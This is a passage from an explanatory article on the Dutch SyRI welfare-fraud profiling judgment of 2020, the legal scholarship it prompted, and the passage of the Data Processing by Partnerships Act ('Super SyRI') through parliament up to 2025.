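Secrecy also decided the argument about discrimination. The coalition argued that SyRI stigmatised poor districts, since searching only there would confirm their bad reputation. In paragraph 6.92, the court noted that FNV and Alston, the UN rapporteur, supported the coalition's view, but it did not quote Alston's brief. Dommering thought such a brief was new in Dutch proceedings, and Ekker believed it had helped make the judges aware of what the case meant for society.

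At the hearing the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". According to Ekker, the judges asked how it chose them and did not get a clear answer. They did not consider the choice unlawful in itself. However, they saw a risk that SyRI would make unintended connections based on bias, for instance against people with a low income or an immigrant background, because it used so much data and relied on risk profiles. They could not see the model, so they could not tell whether the State had done enough to prevent this. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

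Ekker was later asked about rich neighbourhoods, where SyRI might have found more tax fraud. He said the coalition had not raised this in court because "Rich people have a right to privacy too".

The State also lost on supervision, where it had argued that the separate checks by the public bodies in a project were together enough. Each body looked only at its own files, and nobody independent assessed beforehand what the combined files would reveal. The national steering group could only advise, and its members had an interest in catching fraudsters. The inspectorate sat on the steering group, could take part in a project and also made the final selection of risk reports.

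A similar problem arose with the data protection impact assessment, the risk study that the GDPR requires for sensitive kinds of data processing. The State had carried out one for the legislation and thought that individual projects did not need their own, which the GDPR allows in some cases. But the State's assessment was older than the GDPR, and the judges could not establish whether it met the new requirements. They also did not see why the State could not assess each project separately, since they knew of only five. Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed this part of the ruling as support for organisations that want human rights checks built into the design of such systems.

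As a last defence, the State cited earlier judgments in which the highest court for social security cases had accepted the linking of files. The Hague judges replied that those cases involved limited data and profiles with an objective justification. They did not object in principle to risk profiles or insist that the State publish SyRI's model. Other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy, but the legislation did not contain enough of them.

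### One claim out of nine

The coalition had made nine claims, apart from costs.

| What the coalition asked for | What the court decided |
| --- | --- |
| Three rulings that the legislation, parts of it and the data processing under it were unlawful | Dismissed; no separate interest after the partial win on binding effect |
| A declaration that the SyRI legislation is not binding | Granted for Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree; refused for Section 64 of the Act |
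| A ruling that the tax administration broke its duty of confidentiality | Dismissed; partly unsubstantiated, partly no separate interest |
| Disclosure of the risk models used in Eindhoven and Capelle | Dismissed; the coalition could go to an administrative court |
| A ruling that the Benefits Intelligence Agency lacked a required data processing agreement | Dismissed; no separate interest and too little explanation |
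| A ban on processing personal data, or at least the two writers' data, in SyRI | Not assessed, because the writers' claims were inadmissible |
| Destruction of all data collected for SyRI | Dismissed; too general, and unsuitable for a collective action |

Hendrickx and Wisman called this a "landslide victory". The coalition had told the judges at the hearing that its main aim was to have the legislation declared not binding, so the victory was bigger than it looks in the table. Without Section 65 and Chapter 5a, which specifically governed SyRI, the ministry had no legal basis for using it. The ruling formally applied only to the four remaining organisations and the people they represented, but this was not much of a restriction because Privacy First represented all citizens of the Netherlands. The State also had to pay €3,250.51 in costs.

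The ruling on Section 64 was a more serious limit on the coalition's victory. That section allows public bodies to form partnerships and exchange data to combat fraud, and the court found that it did not by itself conflict with Article 8. The coalition's claim to disclosure failed, so the models stayed secret, even though their secrecy was largely why the coalition had won.

### A detour through European law

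Legal scholars argued most about how the court had used the GDPR. The court read three of the regulation's general principles into Article 8 ECHR: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the original purpose of collecting them) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). It did not rule on whether SyRI breached any specific article of the GDPR. The judges reasoned that EU law protects personal data as well as the Convention does, and sometimes better. They saw no sign that the Convention's minimum protection was lower than that of the general principles of EU law.

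Dommering called this "circular reasoning" (*cirkelredenering*). EU law must offer at least as much protection as the Convention, but any extra protection in EU law does not automatically become part of the Convention, which belongs to a separate legal order with more member states. He thought the court should also have declared a breach of EU law itself. Appelman and colleagues also thought the court had justified the link poorly, and asked why it had not applied the GDPR alongside Article 8. They suspect that the judges wanted the GDPR's more precise standards without a technical analysis of its provisions, which might have meant putting questions to the EU's Court of Justice first.

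The objection is convincing in legal theory, but the State had not made it. According to the judgment, both sides' arguments implied that SyRI had to satisfy these principles under Article 8. The result was close to ideal for the coalition, which got the GDPR's principles applied without having to argue over its exceptions for fraud detection.

Çapkurt and Schuurmans were more positive. They too wondered why the court needed the GDPR, but they welcomed the stronger protection for citizens. The European Court of Human Rights usually draws on a 1981 data protection treaty, which is less detailed than the GDPR and does not list transparency as a principle.

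Meuwese was surprised that the court concentrated on Article 8, because she took unequal treatment to be the coalition's main argument. It often was in the campaign, but in court the coalition had confirmed that Article 8 was the core of its case, so the judges were following its lawyers' strategy.

Her stronger criticism is that the court explained why SyRI in its existing form was unlawful but did not set conditions for a lawful system. She wrote that the judgment "merely sets the stage for the next judicial battle", because SyRI had overstepped the limits so clearly that the judges did not need to define them exactly. Çapkurt and Schuurmans agreed that the judgment offered no ready-made framework but did not blame the judges, who had received very little information about the system and only had to decide whether this law went too far.

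Çapkurt and Schuurmans therefore offered their own advice. A government should start with a modest system and add data only if it can show that it needs them. For simple tasks it should prefer decision trees, which people can check for errors if the government gives them access. It should also test what a model does in practice, because a neutral-looking indicator can still disadvantage a group. For example, a model might treat owning a pet as a sign that someone is caring and therefore less likely to commit fraud. People with a migration background are less likely to have pets, so they would benefit less often. Çapkurt and Schuurmans also cite a case note by Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), which describes a complaints system that gave more weight to the word "complaint" than to *teringzooi*, roughly "bloody mess". This favoured residents of Amsterdam-Zuid over those of Amsterdam-Noord.

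## 2020-2026: what the judgment changed, and the dispute over "Super SyRI"

One member of the coalition told Voeten that they had expected the court only to order changes to SyRI, and would have counted that as a victory too. On the day of the judgment, Wisman claimed vindication "on all major fundamental points". Vincent Böhre, the director of Privacy First, called the ruling "an important line in the sand" and demanded an immediate end to SyRI and similar systems. FNV's vice-president, Kitty Jong, was happy that the judge had stopped SyRI. Hendrickx said that starting a public discussion about how the government deals with its citizens had been just as important an aim.

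Some of the celebration overstated the judgment. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*, which carried these reactions, said the authorities could no longer simply combine data on citizens without a well-founded suspicion, but the judges had set no such rule. Ekker and Linders said the court had confirmed a violation of EU law, though it had not ruled on that. This mattered later because the coalition spent the next four years accusing the government of ignoring the judgment, and some of those accusations relied on the coalition's own generous reading of it.

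Alston, the UN rapporteur, welcomed the ruling in a statement from Geneva, published by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). He called it one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped welfare authorities from using such technology on human rights grounds. He expected activists in other countries to bring similar cases and predicted "a wake-up call for politicians" in the Netherlands and elsewhere.

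On 23 April 2020 state secretary Tamara van Ark told the House of Representatives that, after consulting her cabinet colleagues, she would not appeal. She also intended to keep exploring the use of risk models in social security. The coalition concluded that the government agreed with the court, but the decision not to appeal doesn't show that. The court had rejected one law for its inadequate limits, not risk profiling as such, so a government that still wanted risk models had good reason to drop SyRI and try again with a better law.

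### Effects on other systems

The same day, Hendrickx and Wisman wrote that public authorities had announced critical revisions of their own fraud systems shortly after the verdict. As examples, they wrote that the employee insurance agency UWV was reviewing its internal systems in response to the judgment, the tax administration had stopped using a fraud detection system, and many municipal councils had begun to question whether comparable local systems were legal.

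By Hendrickx and Wisman's own account, only the UWV review resulted from the ruling, and a review may change nothing. They wrote that the tax administration stopped "after facing investigations" by the data protection authority, which is a different cause. The councils were only asking questions. Hendrickx and Wisman were writing eleven weeks after the judgment, too early to know what any of these bodies would do.

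The legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius examined the ruling in the *European Journal of Social Security* and found its immediate effects limited. The judges had tied their decision to the circumstances of SyRI, so it gives little guidance on automated fraud detection in general. The two scholars still thought the ruling important as a reminder to policymakers that fraud detection must respect privacy and data protection principles, and as confirmation that transparency matters when the State uses personal data.

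This assessment is safer because no other system lost its legal basis on 5 February 2020. Anyone who wanted to stop another system would have had to start a new case or persuade a politician. Hendrickx and Wisman did not really claim otherwise. They counted the wider public debate among the case's biggest victories and warned that change would take continuous effort.

### The bill of 24 April

On 24 April 2020, one day after Van Ark's letter, the government submitted the bill for the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act). The date appears in a later letter to the Senate (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2021).

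The bill gave a legal basis to four existing partnerships. The Financial Expertise Centre protects the integrity of the financial sector, and iCOV traces criminal and unexplained wealth. The regional information and expertise centres (RIECs) fight organised crime, and the Care and Safety Houses deal with people whose problems involve both crime and care. Members of a partnership had to supply data unless they had weighty reasons to refuse. They could analyse the combined data automatically, including by profiling.

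A separate chapter let the government create further partnerships by decree, to combat serious crime or large-scale or systematic misuse of public money. The chapter did not specify which public and private bodies could join or what data they could exchange.

The coalition called the whole package "Super SyRI". The name fits in one respect, since companies such as banks could take part under the WGS, whereas SyRI could use only government files. It fits the four partnerships less well, because none of them existed mainly to check benefit claimants. The chapter on new partnerships was closest to the old system, because it covered misuse of public money, as SyRI had, and its limits were even vaguer.

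On 25 May the coalition sent the cabinet a letter, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (Platform Burgerrechten, 2020), objecting that the government had added the four partnerships only after the Council of State had given its advice. The public had therefore had no chance to comment on them, and neither the Council nor the data protection authority had assessed them. Both bodies had already warned that the essential limits belonged in an Act of Parliament. The coalition asked the cabinet to reconsider the chapter on new partnerships and to submit each of the four existing ones as a separate bill.

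Wisman used stronger words in public, saying in Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet* that all personal data would become "fair game for mass surveillance" and that the authorities could use them against people without suspicion or concrete cause. This exaggerates what the four partnerships would do, since each had a stated purpose, but it was a reasonable warning about the chapter on new partnerships, because the bill hardly limited what a future minister might set up. Wisman also complained that the bill was being rushed. The Christian Democrats (CDA) had tried to get it debated on 15 May and, by the coalition's account, fell one vote short.

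The government defended the bill by saying that the partnerships were already sharing data and that a law would impose clear conditions on them. This argument had some merit, because voting the bill down would not in itself have closed any of the partnerships. But SyRI had also begun as a practice without a law, and passing one had not fixed its problems.

### What the House changed

The House passed the bill on 17 December 2020. That same day, a parliamentary committee published its report on the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax administration had wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters. According to NJCM's *Contribution to the Fourth Universal Periodic Review of the Kingdom of Netherlands* (2022), the tax administration's risk model had treated foreign nationality as a risk factor.

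The overview of the votes by the Tweede Kamer (2020) shows what members tried to change.

| Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Always disclose the patterns and indicators behind an automated analysis | Adopted |
| Ban algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check | Adopted unanimously |
| Let parliament approve or reject new members of a partnership in advance | Adopted |
| Allow partnerships to pass their results to one another | Adopted |
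| A motion on the duty to prevent discrimination and other human rights violations | Adopted |
| Let the new powers lapse after five years | Rejected |
| Make supplying data optional | Rejected |
| Delete the chapter on new partnerships | Rejected |
| A motion to consult the Council of State and the data protection authority again | Rejected |

The coalition lost on its main demands, since the bill was not split and kept the chapter on new partnerships. But the case's clearest effect on legislation was two amendments on algorithms, which addressed the lack of transparency that had led the court to strike down SyRI. One, by Kathalijne Buitenweg of the green party GroenLinks, banned untraceable results. Its explanation mentioned SyRI, and every party voted for it. The other removed an exception that would have let a partnership keep its indicators secret. It passed even though the governing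 parties VVD, CDA and ChristenUnie voted against it.

### The Senate did not reject it

The Senate did not reject Super SyRI, although Voeten's thesis says that it "luckily" did. Voeten's source is a November 2021 news item from the union FNV, with a headline saying that the proposal could go in the bin for good. The union was probably expressing a hope, which Voeten presented as a Senate decision.

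FNV had some reason to be hopeful that month, because the data protection authority had just sent the Senate its opinion on the bill (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). According to a summary by the NJCM, a member of the coalition, the authority warned that the bill could allow mass surveillance, breached the presumption of innocence and was more damaging than the SyRI law. Nine days later, the Council of State wrote in a letter that the same bill was an important improvement on current practice (Raad van State, 2021). The authority considered what the law would permit, while the Council compared it with existing partnerships that were running on little more than their own agreements.

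In December 2021 the government gave way on the chapter the coalition disliked most, disabling the power to create partnerships by decree and promising an amendment. Senators from the VVD, the largest governing party, said this removed the biggest hurdle, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Voorlopig verslag van de vaste commissie voor Justitie en Veiligheid* (2022). But the coalition argued in a February 2022 letter, published by Privacy First, that the bill still left essential limits to be set by decree, although Article 10 of the Constitution requires an Act of Parliament for restrictions on privacy.

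The SyRI-coalitie's last appeal, *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), is dated 14 May 2024. The government could still set up a partnership by decree in an urgent situation and ask parliament for a legal basis afterwards. The coalition warned that by then the partnership would be an established practice that parliament could hardly undo. Partners could exchange suspicions, signals and whole blacklists as well as facts, and a single partner could block a person's request to see the data.

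The most serious objection in the letter was that partners could then coordinate their "interventions", so that several of them used their separate powers against the same person. The coalition called this punishment without criminal law, because no criminal court would have to rule on the accusation behind it.

It attached three cases from the regional press, including a man from Twente wrongly branded a drug suspect and a youth worker from Breda suspected of subsidy fraud. The cases are evidence that shared suspicions can ruin someone's life. But all three happened before the law existed, so they also support the government's reason for wanting it, which was that the existing practice lacked rules.

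The Senate, which can only accept or reject bills, accepted this one on 18 June 2024. The Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) records reversals by D66 and the Labour Party. D66 had voted against the bill in the House while in government, but now voted for it. The Labour Party had voted for it in 2020, but its joint group with GroenLinks now voted against it, with one dissenter. The group's spokesman, Recourt, described a dilemma, because the law substantially improved current practice but its legal protection was still too low. Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals saw no dilemma, because the minister could not guarantee that the law would never lead to another benefits affair.

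D66 explained that the minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, had persuaded it with promises about the committees that advise on whether a partnership's data processing is lawful. The committees could bring in independent outside experts on complex questions, and there would be interim reports and a review after one year. In 2020, as a VVD member of the House, Yeşilgöz had proposed abolishing these committees as a disproportionate burden, then withdrew the proposal.

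Another reassurance was that the WGS, unlike the SyRI legislation, requires partnerships to notify people whose data they exchange. There are exceptions, and according to the trade publication Computable, Yeşilgöz persuaded a majority that these would not become the rule. The coalition feared they would. Only practice can show who is right.

The Act took effect on 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) presents it as setting strict conditions for four existing partnerships. A companion act, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024), is meant to ensure that parliament is involved before the government designates any others. By December 2026 the law had been in force for 21 months, and the first year that the promised review was to cover had ended that March.

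### Why policy did not follow the judgment

Voeten concluded that the campaign had succeeded in court but had not changed the government's course of collecting and linking as much data as possible. An interviewee from FNV had been sure the government would not make the same mistake twice, but now said its "self learning capabilities" were "not very good on this topic".

The thesis offers five explanations. People do not complain about checks they do not notice. Social change is slow, and one interviewee compared it with the time it took for attitudes to climate change and gender equality to shift. Parties lose no votes by neglecting a subject that few voters follow. Fighting fraud sounds good, which puts critics of an anti-fraud system on the defensive. Finally, governments regard digitalisation as a solution to social problems, and it gives them more power over citizens.

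The point about visibility is convincing, since Rotterdam residents learned from union volunteers that SyRI was searching their records. The electoral explanation is less convincing. A Socialist Party member of parliament told Voeten that the governing parties never vote freely and would not let go of this subject, but D66 had voted against the bill eighteen months earlier while in government.

The choice of interviewees probably contributed to this. The three from politics were meant to broaden the view, but they came from the Pirate Party, GroenLinks in Rotterdam and the Socialist Party. Nationally, GroenLinks and the Socialist Party had opposed the WGS in the House. No supporter of the law was asked for a reason, and the list omits the obvious one, that some politicians thought the WGS would protect people better than the unregulated partnerships did. The D66 senators gave that reason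 when they voted for it.

Voeten finished the interviews in June 2022 and could not know how the Senate would vote. The law's adoption supports the thesis's pessimism better than the supposed rejection did. But the campaign leader of Bij Voorbaat Verdacht had noticed a real change in parliament, where the coalition could get no foothold with SyRI but the WGS led to an intense debate. The bill took more than four years to pass, and the government had to back down on the bill's most far-reaching chapter.

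Voeten advised building a broader movement. The coalition knew a great deal about data protection, but an interviewee said privacy organisations "are not built this way" for mobilising people. FNV had supplied that skill in Rotterdam. The WGS did not single out a neighbourhood, so there was no comparable group of residents to mobilise.

### Wisman and the Platform after SyRI

Platform Burgerrechten's later work was mostly letters and responses to draft legislation. In one response, signed by Wisman as chair, it objected to the government's plans for a central facility that would use profiles to find addresses in the population register that might be wrong. Wisman pointed out that matching a profile shows only a correlation, so false positives are likely, and that the resulting lists could become blacklists.

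Wisman also made an argument that was not available against SyRI. An address can be wrong by accident, and then the resident wants it corrected as much as the government does, so fear of tipping off fraudsters cannot justify withholding information from everyone. He added that people must be able to learn why the system had flagged them, "as the court recently ruled" on SyRI. His claim went slightly further than the judgment, which did not prescribe this remedy.

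The Platform used similar reasoning against a draft decree on sharing data about care fraud. It called the proposed warning signals the product of a "black box instrument" and pointed to less intrusive ways to tackle the problem. In his campaign against the WGS, Wisman again raised the issue of people who get into trouble without having done anything wrong. In a statement published by Privacy First, he warned that citizens and entrepreneurs end up on blacklists without a court's involvement and "often through no fault of their own".

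Wisman was still the Platform's chair in May 2024, when the coalition named him as its contact for senators. His VU Amsterdam staff profile lists him as a current board member of the Platform's foundation, a post he has held since January 2021, but does not specify whether he still chairs the board.
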